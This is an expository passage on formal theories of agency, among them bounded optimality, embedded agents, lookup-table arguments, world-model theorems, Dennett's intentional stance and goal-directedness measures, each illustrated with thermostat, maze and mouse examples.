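A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest expected utility of all functions. In tournament chess, no program on a personal computer has this function. A program could find the best move by searching to the end of the game, but that might take 10^50 times too long, and it would lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian propose *bounded optimality* as a more useful standard. A program is bounded-optimal for M if no other program that M can run has a higher expected utility:

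l_opt = argmax V(Agent(l, M), **E**), over all programs l for M

Here **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility. If the machine's memory is finite, at least one program must maximize V. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2^26 bits, or about 67 million, so it can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them has the best expected score at chess, though nobody knows which.

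Russell and Subramanian do find the best programs for some simpler tasks. One is sorting mail, where a machine must read an address and choose a bin before the next letter arrives. In a numerical example, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If it runs only the five-second procedure, it finishes in time with probability 0.5, for an expected value of 0.25. The seven-second procedure alone finishes in time with probability 0.3, for an expected value of 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, the expected values become 0.375 and 0.455, so the slower procedure is better.

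Bounded optimality compares programs only by the functions they implement. If the thermostat's rule and its table both fit on M and both answer in time, they have the same value. The program matters because M limits which functions are available, and a table that doesn't fit in memory is not a candidate.

### Programs that the world runs

A real thermostat hangs on the wall of the room it heats. If the room gets hot enough to damage the thermostat's chip, the program running on it changes. The interaction loop cannot represent this, because in that model the environment affects the agent only through its inputs.

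Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), move the agent into its environment in two stages. A *space-embedded* agent keeps its code and memory in the environment, which can rewrite both. At each time step the agent proposes the next version of its program, and the environment determines the actual next version. A separate machine still does the agent's computing, with no limit on time. For a *space-time-embedded* agent, the environment does the computing too, so the agent can never use more time or memory than the environment provides.

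The definition then no longer needs actions and observations. Let π_t be the contents of the agent's part of the world at time t, and ρ(π_t | π_<t) the probability that the world produces these contents after the earlier ones. Let u be the utility function and γ_t the weight of step t. The value is then

V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) [γ_t u(π_1…π_t) + V(π_1…π_t)]

where the sum runs over all possible contents π_t. The best agent is the initial program π_1 with the highest value, among those up to some maximum length. Nobody chooses anything after that, since the world's dynamics determine all later contents.

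Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A square patch of cells is the agent's initial program, and a pattern inside it is the agent's "heart". The utility is 1 at each step when the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can destroy the heart, so the best initial patch may need to detect and avoid them. It does not have to represent the utility function. Once the grid starts running, the patch and its surroundings affect each other, and the boundary between them may disappear. Orseau and Ring leave open the questions of where such an agent ends and what it means for it to die.

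Embedding also undermines Russell and Subramanian's argument that two systems with the same agent function always get the same score. An environment that contains the agent's code can respond to that code directly. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that never rewards that agent and always rewards every other agent. In such an environment, the thermostat with the rule could score zero while the thermostat with the table gets the maximum score.

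### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, embed the agent through its beliefs. A standard Bayesian agent is uncertain about its environment and treats its own actions as something separate. Their agent is uncertain about which *universe* it lives in, where a universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its inputs. The agent predicts with the weighted average ρ of all the universes it considers. After it takes action a following history h, it changes the weight of each universe according to how well that universe predicted the action:

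w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Its own behaviour is therefore evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose two thermostats from the same batch hang in neighbouring cold rooms, and the batch is equally likely to be all working or all reversed. At first, one thermostat assigns probability one half to its own output being *heat*, and the same to its neighbour's. After it outputs *heat*, it assigns probability one to its neighbour doing so too. A thermostat with beliefs only about its environment would stay at one half, because it would not count its own output as evidence.

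This affects what the agent chooses. Meulemans and colleagues use *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Their agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate. The universal prior supports this kind of reasoning because it gives more weight to universes with shorter programs. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, since much of one agent's description also serves for the other.

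The agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth only if the agent gives the actual universe positive weight from the start, which is called having a *grain of truth*. This is difficult to arrange when agents predict each other. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, plans with a mixture of all environments that programs can generate. No program can compute AIXI, so the mixture excludes any world that contains a second AIXI. Adding the second agent to the first one's mixture would change how the first one behaves, and the second one's mixture might then not include the changed agent. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this circularity by proving that a predictor exists that programs in its own hypothesis class can consult. Their agents still have separate actions and inputs, a distinction that Orseau and Ring's definition does not use.

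### Block's lookup table

If agency or intelligence depends on the program, a definition based on behaviour may include systems that lack it. The philosopher Ned Block made this argument about intelligence in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour, using its programmers' list of every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. A judge would find its replies as sensible as an intelligent person's. Block held that the only intelligence involved is the programmers', so intelligence cannot simply be the capacity to respond sensibly.

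One reply is that the table would be too big. If the judge has only ten sensible things to type at each of 100 turns, the table must cover 10^100 sequences, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Any machine that passes such a test in practice must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

Block answered that he was arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and that a merely possible machine is enough to refute such a claim. This seems right. But people often want to know what is inside an actual system, and the reply from size is useful for that. The reply relies on more than behaviour, because it needs an upper limit on the system's size, which is a fact about its inside.

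### How long a table has to be

Alfred Harwood made the reply from size precise in 2025. He counts a program as a lookup table if it stores a representation of every input-output pair and searches this list for the right one. The program may compress the entries, as long as it is still clear where each one begins and ends.

Suppose the table has m entries, counting inputs and outputs together, and that entry i occurs n_i times and has a code word of ℓ_i bits. The table then takes Σ n_i ℓ_i bits. Any code that can be read without separators must satisfy Σ 2^−ℓ_i ≤ 1, which is the condition that the programs of the universal prior also meet. Under this condition, the total is smallest when ℓ_i = log(m/n_i), so that frequent entries get short code words. The shortest possible table has a length of

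L_min = Σ n_i log(m/n_i)

The ten-step thermostat table has 2,046 rows of two entries each, or 4,092 entries. Each sequence of readings occurs once and needs about 12 bits. *Heat* and *off* occur 1,023 times each and need 2 bits per occurrence. The whole table therefore needs 2,046 × (12 + 2) bits, or about 28,600. A twenty-step table needs about 50 million bits, but the thermostat's rule stays the same length. If a thermostat's program has only 5,000 bits and responds correctly to all 2,046 sequences, it can't be a table of Harwood's kind.

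Harwood's example is a black box that runs a million-bit program and seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If all inputs and outputs in the test are different, L_min is m log m, which reaches a million bits at about m = 63,000. After about 31,500 correct answers, each with one input and one output, the program is too short to be a lookup table.

The formula leaves out the part of the program that translates entries into code words and back. Suppose a box that adds 1 to a number is tested on 100 inputs of a billion bits each. The table has 200 entries, and the formula gives only about 1,500 bits. If the inputs are patternless, the decoder would have to contain the outputs almost in full, unless it computed the function itself. Real tables of this kind are therefore far longer than the bound.

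But other kinds of table can be shorter. The thermostat's program could number the 2,046 sequences in a fixed order and store only the outputs, one bit each. That takes less than a tenth of Harwood's figure, and the 5,000-bit program could be such a list. His definition excludes the list because it doesn't represent the inputs, though most people would still call it a table. The list also grows exponentially, to more than two million bits for twenty steps, so the general argument still holds if the test is long enough.

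A program that is too short to be a table of every input and its output may still contain a smaller table. For example, a heating controller could find the correct target temperature for every date by working out the day of the week and looking it up in a table with seven rows. A short program may also compute a different function that happens to match the expected one on every input in the test. And a program that computes a function need not have a goal or a plan.

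### The agent structure problem

In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth described his own version of the question in 2022 and offered a bounty for progress on it. He was interested in systems that steer far-away parts of the world, and he regarded this as a question about *selection theorems*, his term for results about what a system must be like inside if it passes some test of behaviour. *Agent structure problem*, a short statement from the agent-theory research group Dovetail, presents the "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure.

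Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, sets out what an exact version would need. Altair's working idea of agent structure has three parts:

- a model of the world, which starts out ignorant and improves as inputs arrive
- a planner, which uses the model to predict the results of possible actions
- a representation of values, which picks the result to aim for

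A policy shows agent-like behaviour if it performs well in a wide range of environments. The range has to be wide because a simple trick can succeed in a narrow one. In a maze with no loops, a system that always follows the left wall will find the way out without a model or a planner.

A big enough table could do well in any finite test, so Altair also limits the length of the policy's description. The limit must be at least the length of an ideal agent's program, because a lower one might exclude every policy that performs well. Altair hopes for a theorem that gives a program's minimum degree of agent structure based on its length, how long it has run, and how far its performance falls short of the ideal. This minimum should approach an ideal agent's degree of structure as the run gets longer and the program length and performance shortfall get smaller.

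Altair acknowledges that this isn't yet a conjecture, because most of the terms are undefined. The most important undefined term is the degree of agent structure. Altair also allows that the idea may be false, and that some family of policies might reach perfect performance with no agent structure. Dovetail would welcome an answer either way. If the idea is mostly right, observing a system's behaviour would give a bound on how agentic it is. If it is wrong, some systems could perform reliably in many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous.

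### What a robust automaton must contain

A theorem from Dovetail's research fellowship lets us infer something about structure from behaviour in a simple case, where the policy is a finite automaton. A *finite automaton* has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them as it reads symbols one by one. Here it reads a coded description of the goal and the history, and the state it ends in determines its action. A thermostat that reads only temperatures can be an automaton with two states, one for each of the transducers H and W in the previous section.

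The theorem uses a sequence of growing finite environments, each containing all the states and goals of the one before. No transition leads from the earlier states to the newly added ones. An *initial condition* is a starting state paired with a goal. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its probabilities of success over all initial conditions, and its *robustness* is how fast this sum grows as the environments get larger.

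A lookup table in this setting is a finite list of inputs with an action for each, plus one default action for all other inputs. Every input includes the starting state and the goal, so the list covers only finitely many initial conditions. From any other initial condition, the table takes its default action at every step, like a constant policy. It can therefore outperform that constant policy by at most a fixed amount, however large the environment.

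Suppose each enlargement adds ten initial conditions, and constant policies succeed in two of every ten. A table succeeds in all of the first 1,000 and then always gives its default action, so it succeeds in two of every ten after that. A second policy succeeds in eight of every ten throughout. After 100 enlargements, the table has 1,000 successes and the second policy has 800. The second policy then gains six more successes than the table with each enlargement, so it is ahead from the 134th onwards.

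By this argument, an automaton that is more robust than every constant policy can't be a lookup table. At least two of its actions must therefore each be the response to infinitely many inputs. If only one were, the remaining inputs would form a finite list, and the automaton would be a lookup table with that action as its default. Because the automaton has finitely many states, it can give the same action for infinitely many inputs only if it can pass through a cycle of states before reaching that action. It must therefore contain at least two distinct *classifying cycles*, one for each of the two actions.

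The cycles are distinct because they go with different actions, but they need not be separate loops. A device that alternates between *heat* and *off* regardless of its readings has two states and a single loop through both, which counts once for each action. The ordinary thermostat has two separate cycles, because H returns to itself after *cold* and W returns to itself after *warm*. Both devices have the structure that the theorem guarantees, even though one of them ignores its readings. The theorem shows that a robust policy uses some pattern that continues indefinitely, but that pattern need not involve a model, a planner or values. Extending the result from finite automata to more powerful programs is left for future work.

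### Recovering a model of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a much stronger theorem about the first of Altair's three parts. If an agent can achieve enough different goals, one can work out from its policy how its environment behaves.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes the state fully, and that it can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states stay the same over time, and there are at least two actions. The policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an additional input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. One example is heating a cold room at some point and then finding it warm at the next step. A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's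 probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. An ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify, because it has no input for goals.

The proof works by offering the agent bets and observing which side it takes. In the draughty room from the first section, heating brings *warm* with probability p = 0.9. Suppose an observer who doesn't know p gives the agent a goal that can be met in two ways. Either the agent starts with *off* and then at most k of its next ten attempts to heat a cold room succeed, or it starts with *heat* and then more than k succeed. There is no deadline, so the agent can always wait for the room to get cold again, but it can't influence whether the heating works. The best it can do is use its first action to choose the more likely alternative.

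For k = 8, the probability of at most eight successes is 0.26, so the agent should start with *heat*. For k = 9, the probability of at most nine is 0.65, so it should start with *off*. An observer who sees the agent's choice change between k = 8 and k = 9 can conclude that p is near 0.9, without ever watching the heater. An imperfect agent may change its choice slightly too early or too late, but this matters less as the series of trials gets longer. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of p is at most

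√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.045 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0045 for depth 10,001. Even if δ is close to 1, a large enough n makes the error arbitrarily small. For rare events, however, the error can be large compared with a very small p, so an agent may perform well without having learned about them.

The theorem requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, its policy gives no useful bounds on the environment's probabilities. A thermostat whose only goal is a *warm* next reading will choose *heat* whether heating produces one 90 per cent or 30 per cent of the time, provided that not heating produces one less often.

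They also tested the method on agents that violate its assumptions. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

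*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose its actions partly at random, provided that δ is less than one half. Without this limit, it could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing. For deterministic agents, the paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between just two sequences of successes and failures. In the ten-trial bet, by comparison, the alternative "at most eight successes" covers 1,013 sequences. With the simpler goals, the agent might choose between r successes in a row and a single failure. If p = 0.9, the probability of 21 successes in a row is 0.109 and that of 22 is 0.098, while the probability of a failure is 0.1. An optimal agent therefore prefers the successes for r = 21 and the failure for r = 22, which places p between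 0.897 and 0.901.

Cifuentes also removes the assumption that the agent observes the state fully. The theorem holds even if all states look the same to the agent. This is odd, because such an agent could never learn anything about the world from its inputs. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve them without noticing. After the first action it can move at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually make the required number of trials. Only the first action has to reflect the true probability. If the goals referred to observations, an agent could be optimal without any information about the underlying states.

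Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. The theorem also takes the goals as given, so it does not show whether the system has values of its own. The word "contain" in the title has a weak sense, because the method uses only the policy's outputs and therefore gives the same result for every program that computes the policy. One such program could be a table that lists the right action for each combination of goal, state and stage of progress towards the goal. By the theorem's standard, this table contains a model of the world as much as a program that plans does.

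## The agent as a system best explained by a goal

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, calls something an intentional system if an observer can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Whether something is an intentional system is therefore relative to the observer's strategy, and its material and origin don't matter. Agency in this sense depends on how well a certain kind of description fits the system, whereas definitions by function and by program treat it as a property of the system itself.

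His main example is a chess computer whose opponent wants to predict its next move. The opponent could take the *physical stance* and use the laws of nature to trace the currents through the machine, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The opponent could also take the *design stance*, reading the program and assuming that every part works as designed. By 1971, the best chess computers were already too complex for this, even for their designers. The opponent can still take the *intentional stance*, assuming that the computer has certain information and goals and working out the most rational move.

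Dennett regards the choice of stance as pragmatic. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. The design and intentional stances are more convenient than the physical stance, but their predictions can fail in more ways. A prediction from the design stance fails if a part breaks, and one from the intentional stance also fails if a weakness in the program leads it to play a bad move.

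We use the intentional stance on animals all the time. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without having studied mice in mazes. The stance is less convincing for a thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett takes it to mean that the thermostat noticed the room was colder than 65 degrees, wanted it to be exactly 65, and believed that closing the switch would get it there. This seems to add nothing to "it closes the switch below 65 degrees". Bennett contrasts this with an animal that seeks food in many ways, each triggered by different sensory inputs. In physiological terms, these behaviours probably share nothing that sets them apart from the animal's other behaviour, but "it is looking for food" covers them all.

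### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used a test from algorithmic information theory to answer the objection that goals exist only in the observer's mind if everyone may choose their own stance. He drew six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row by alternating ten black dots with ten white dots, starting with black, to make five black bars, but it got some of the dots wrong. The share of wrong dots is 1 per cent in the cleanest frame, 25 per cent in two others, and 50 per cent in the worst, which is indistinguishable from noise.

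Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Another way is to send the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. The cleanest frame has about nine exceptions, and ten bits are enough to locate each, so the list takes about 90 bits. With 25 per cent noise, a plain list of the 225 exceptions would take more than 900 bits, but a code that numbers all possible sets of 225 dots takes only about 725. With 50 per cent noise, no code saves anything on average, and sending the rule only adds bits. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

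Dennett argues that sending a short name such as "F" in place of a frame's 900 bits does not count as compressing it, because the name has to belong to a general system. A system with a name for every possible frame of 900 dots needs names of up to 900 bits. Giving one frame a short name is the same trick as building a universal machine with a particular string wired in.

Dennett then extends the argument from dot patterns to goals, using the Game of Life, the grid of on-off cells that Orseau and Ring also used. Patterns in this grid can form a computer that plays chess. An observer who applies the rule for the cells can predict the grid perfectly, but must calculate trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who recognises the chess player can instead work out White's best move and predict roughly what the grid will do next. This second method is less reliable, because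 the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

This example differs from the frames because the chess interpretation hardly shortens an exact description. Given the starting grid, a program of a few lines can already print everything that follows. The interpretation mainly saves time, which program length alone doesn't measure, and it ignores details that don't matter to a chess opponent.

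Dennett also accepts that one set of data can contain several real patterns. Suppose two people bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and expects few. Both can get rich, and Jones may even do better by making more bets with less work. Dennett thinks that two interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires could likewise both predict well over the long run but disagree about a crucial decision, with no deeper fact to settle which is right.

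### A utility function for every policy

Every system maximises some utility function, so defining an agent as a system that does this would be simpler than using description length but would not exclude anything. For any deterministic policy π, let the utility function u_π be 1 for a history in which every action is the one π prescribes, and 0 for all other histories. A system that follows π gets the highest possible utility. The thermostat stuck on *heat* maximises the number of times it outputs *heat*, and a stone maximises a utility function that rewards its actual behaviour.

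Such contrived utility functions explain nothing, because describing u_π takes as many bits as describing π, up to a constant. Writing down u_π requires writing down π, and anyone who has u_π can recover π from it. A goal is informative only if its description is shorter than that of the behaviour it accounts for.

Orseau and colleagues give three examples from Dennett. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone more directly than a desire to reach the ground does, because one would also have to explain why a stone with that desire takes a parabolic path. For the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the goal is the simpler description. "It wants to win at Go" is short, while a mechanical description consists mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. The network plays at a high level even without searching ahead, simply by reacting to the position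 on the board, so the intentional stance can suit a system that does no planning. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple.

### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

*Agents and Devices* turns this comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and weighs device explanations, which give the input-output mapping directly, against agent explanations, which give a utility function and derive the outputs from it.

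The device side is a weighted average over all the mappings d that the observer considers:

M_d = Σ w_d × (probability that d gives to the observed outputs, given the inputs)

The agent side takes more work. For each utility function u, the observer has to know which actions would be best. This requires a model μ of the environment, which may itself be uncertain, so that the agent can learn. The value of taking action a after history h is

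V(h, a) = Σ μ(o | h, a) × [ u(hao) + γ max V(hao, a′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next observations o, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later utility count for less. This is a form of the *Bellman equation*. An action is best if no other has a higher value.

Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues allow an error rate ε. At each step the agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε, choosing evenly among them in both cases. Because the observer doesn't know ε, they average over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose there are always two possible actions, of which one is best, and the system took the best one in r of T steps. The average is then

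∫ (1 − ε)^r ε^(T−r) dε = 1 / [ (T + 1) × C(T, r) ]

where C(T, r) is the number of ways to choose r steps out of T. Averaging this over all the utility functions under consideration, each with its weight, gives M_g. The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of explanation, so Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

For example, suppose a thermostat receives five cold and five warm readings, and its only possible goal is to keep the room near its target. The best action is then *heat* after *cold* and *off* after *warm*. A working thermostat takes the best action all ten times, and the formula gives 1/11. A thermostat stuck on *heat* takes it five times, and the formula gives 1/(11 × 252) = 1/2,772, which is worse than the 1/1,024 for ten coin tosses.

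On the device side, the probabilities of *heat* after *cold* and after *warm* are two separate unknown numbers, again averaged over all values. Five identical responses to one reading then have probability 1/6, so each thermostat's full set of responses has probability 1/36. The working thermostat is an agent with probability 36/47, or about 0.77, and the stuck one with probability 1/78, or about 0.01.

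These probabilities depend on small choices by the observer, so Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case in this calculation too. Suppose we add a second goal, to make the room as hot as possible, and give each goal a weight of one half. The stuck thermostat's behaviour then fits one of the two goals perfectly, and each thermostat is an agent with probability 0.62. The device side was also at a disadvantage because it had two numbers to learn and the agent side had one. With only the original goal and a hundred perfect responses, the probability for the working thermostat rises to 0.96. If we replace the device side with an even mixture of the four simple rules, with a single error rate, the probability is about two thirds and stays there however long the run is.

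The thermostat also shows that the formula requires little of an agent when there are only two actions. A thermostat that did the wrong thing every time would also get 1/11, because the average includes error rates close to 1.

If u is constant, all actions are equally good and every policy is trivially optimal. But such a goal does not help explain the agent's behaviour, because predictions based on it give every action the same probability and so are no better than chance.

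### Trials in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small maze with four coloured balloons. The experimenter decides every move, so there is no agent or device inside the triangle, and the method can assess only the path.

The devices react to what is in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons) and to the last move. This makes 24 situations, each with its own unknown probabilities for the four moves. There are 4^24 such deterministic devices, nearly 300 trillion. The agents have four possible goals, one for each balloon.

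The results are negative log likelihoods, −ln M_d and −ln M_g, so a lower number means a better explanation. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the device scored 18.16 and the agent 11.31. The difference is 6.85, so the path was e^6.85 ≈ 944 times as probable under the agent mixture. With even prior odds, the probability of an agent is 944/945, or about 0.999. Here are the results for all of the paths, including the wall-following figures that Orseau and colleagues report, with probabilities calculated in the same way:

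| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 1 in 290 million |
| Following walls | 26.09 | 43.33 | 1 in 31 million |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| Change of goal | 64.49 | 30.30 | almost 1 |
| Change of goal, switching not modelled | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 in a trillion |
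| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The slow route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. The triangle still counts as an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and few paths get there at all. The rule "turn right at a wall" is simple enough to explain the wall-following without giving the triangle a goal of avoiding walls. The trial never compared the rule with that goal, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals.

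The triangle first headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If the agent could have only one goal, half of the path would count as a long series of errors. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. A switch at step 50 adds about ln 51 + ln 4 = 5.3 to the description length of the path, about as much as guessing four moves at random. A single switch still leaves the description short, but switching every other step makes it longer than it would be with no explanation at all.

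The comparison shows only which of two explanations is better, and both may be bad. The equivalent of Dennett's dot-by-dot list here is a model that rolls a fair four-sided die for each move, which would score ln 4 = 1.39 per step. Its score for the hundred random moves is 138.6, which is better than either mixture's. The probability of 0.92 for a device is therefore no sign of a device-like pattern, and Orseau and colleagues say that neither description explains this path well. Random moves do have a short description if it only has to reproduce their statistics. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later collection of Dennett's essays, makes this point against his criterion, arguing that one can model coin tossing by tossing a coin.

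The same yardstick gives 34.7 for the 25 steps in circles, so the device explanation captures a real pattern there and the agent explanation does not. It gives 91.5 for the slow route. Both explanations do better than that, so this path contains two real patterns in Dennett's sense, one much better than the other.

The trials are a limited test of the intentional stance. The four goals were hand-picked, which excluded the contrived utility functions. They also treat errors crudely, because an error rate makes all bad moves equally likely. A weak chess player who has no chance against a grandmaster is still trying to win, and most of the player's bad moves looked good at the time. An observer taking the intentional stance would explain those moves by false beliefs. Allowing the agent an imperfect model of the environment would help in principle, but the agents in the maze know where everything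 is.

### A planner inside the device

The general version of the method replaces the 24 situations and four goals with universal priors, one over all computable devices and one over all computable utility functions. This avoids choosing goals by hand, but Orseau and colleagues point out that it creates a problem.

A device can be any program, including one that plans. Suppose a planner of c bits takes the description of a utility function u and returns the best actions for it. If u has a description of ℓ(u) bits, then the planner and the description together form a device of about ℓ(u) + c bits, which behaves exactly like an agent with the goal u. Its weight is 2^−c times the weight of u. The same holds for every goal whose best actions a program can work out, so

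M_d ≥ 2^−c × M_g

The odds in favour of an agent cannot exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches. In the maze, each purposeful step added to the evidence for an agent, but with the universal prior the evidence stops growing once a program that implements the planner dominates the device hypotheses.

The constant might be large enough to be decisive, but it depends on the reference machine. On a machine where the planner takes 5,000 bits, the odds could reach 2^5000 to 1. On a machine with a built-in three-bit planning instruction, the odds could never exceed 8 to 1, so the probability that something is an agent could never exceed 8/9. The invariance theorem allows both machines.

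Contrived utility functions produce a similar limit in the other direction. Any deterministic device of ℓ bits can also be described as an agent whose goal is to act like that device, and this goal takes ℓ bits plus a constant. The device explanation's advantage is therefore at most that constant plus the bits needed to learn that the error rate is zero, which number about 20 after a million steps. So under universal priors, each kind of explanation can imitate the other using a limited number of extra bits, which restricts how strongly behaviour can favour either.

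### Charging for computation time

Orseau and colleagues propose instead to weigh devices by the *speed prior*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002. It depends on a program's running time as well as its length. Doubling the running time lowers a program's weight roughly as much as adding one bit to its length. Unlike the universal prior, the speed prior is computable.

Under this proposal, planning adds many bits to a program's complexity. Suppose a chess device considers 30 moves in every position. Looking six moves ahead means examining 30^6 positions, about 730 million, which adds about 29 bits. Each further move adds about five more. The number of bits needed to imitate an agent therefore depends on how much planning its goal requires, so no single constant covers all goals. The proposal also fits Dennett's example of the chess player in the Game of Life, where the intentional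 stance saves more time than bits.

But the comparison now unfairly favours the agent explanation, because computing time counts towards a device's complexity, while solving the Bellman equation adds nothing to an agent's. Suppose a device has a 30-bit program that runs for about a thousand steps. The running time adds about 10 bits, for a total of about 40. The contrived goal of acting like this device takes about 30 bits, ignoring constants, and working out the best actions adds none. The agent explanation is therefore simpler, as it would be for almost any device, so almost everything looks like an agent.

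To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising goals more heavily, for instance by giving a utility function the weight 2^−2ℓ(u) instead of 2^−ℓ(u). The contrived goal's penalty is then 60 bits, which makes the device the better explanation.

This repairs the example, but the theory gives no reason to choose a factor of two. A simple device still counts as an agent if it computes for long enough. A 30-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps counts as 70 bits, and its contrived goal counts as 60. The correction also penalises genuine goals that are complicated. A 300-bit goal counts as 600 bits, so a device that contains the same goal and a 100-bit planner will be the better explanation unless the planning takes more than 2^200 steps. Orseau and colleagues offer the factor only as an example, and their maze trials used neither the speed prior nor this correction.

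### Goals against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares goals with chance alone rather than with mechanisms. It also starts from Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified if it helps to predict the system. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better the goal predicts the system's decisions than a random guess would.

The first step is to say what behaviour a utility function predicts. An optimal policy would be too narrow, because a clumsy system can have a goal too. So for each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, one takes the policy that reaches exactly this level and is otherwise as random as possible. Its randomness expresses that we assume nothing about the system except how well it does. For a single decision, these policies have the form

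π_β(a | h) = exp(β × U(h, a)) / Σ exp(β × U(h, a′))

where U(h, a) is the expected utility of action a after history h, and the sum runs over all possible actions a′. The number β measures how reliably the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal policy.

The goal-directedness of a policy π towards U is then

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π′(a | h) − log(1/n) ) ]

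The maximum is over all of these policies π′, the sum is over the system's decisions, and n is the number of options at each decision. E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction comes from β = ln 2, which gives the two directions weights of 2 and 1/2 and therefore probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess it is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

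A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because β may be negative. The measure captures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, whether they are good or bad. The paper mentions the option of giving such a mouse a negative score but keeps the simpler version.

Doubling all utilities doesn't change MEG, because β adjusts to the utility function. The usual method for inferring goals effectively fixes β at 1, so its result does change. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, it gives an average log probability of −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, so the mouse seems to want the cheese more even though only the units have changed. MEG is also always zero for a goal that the system can't influence.

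If the goal is unknown, one can take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions. Contrived utility functions then become a problem again, because every deterministic policy has the maximum score for some utility function of its own actions. MEG avoids this by using only utility functions of chosen *target variables* other than the actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For this target there are effectively three utility functions, since the mouse can want the cheese, want to avoid it or be indifferent. The alternative is to penalise complicated utility functions, as Orseau and colleagues do and as Vanessa Kosoy does in a later measure.

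A utility function that leaves out the actions can still depend on them indirectly. In a room where heating always brings *warm* and turning the heater off always brings *cold*, each action can be inferred from the next reading. A utility function of the readings alone can then reward any sequence of actions, just as one that includes the actions can.

The measure also doesn't compare goals with devices as explanations, so it doesn't test whether a simple rule would predict a system's behaviour equally well. If half of the readings are cold, a working thermostat gets the maximum score for keeping the room near its target. A thermostat stuck on *heat* scores zero for that goal, but it gets the maximum score for making the room as hot as possible. By this measure, both are as goal-directed as a system with two options can be.

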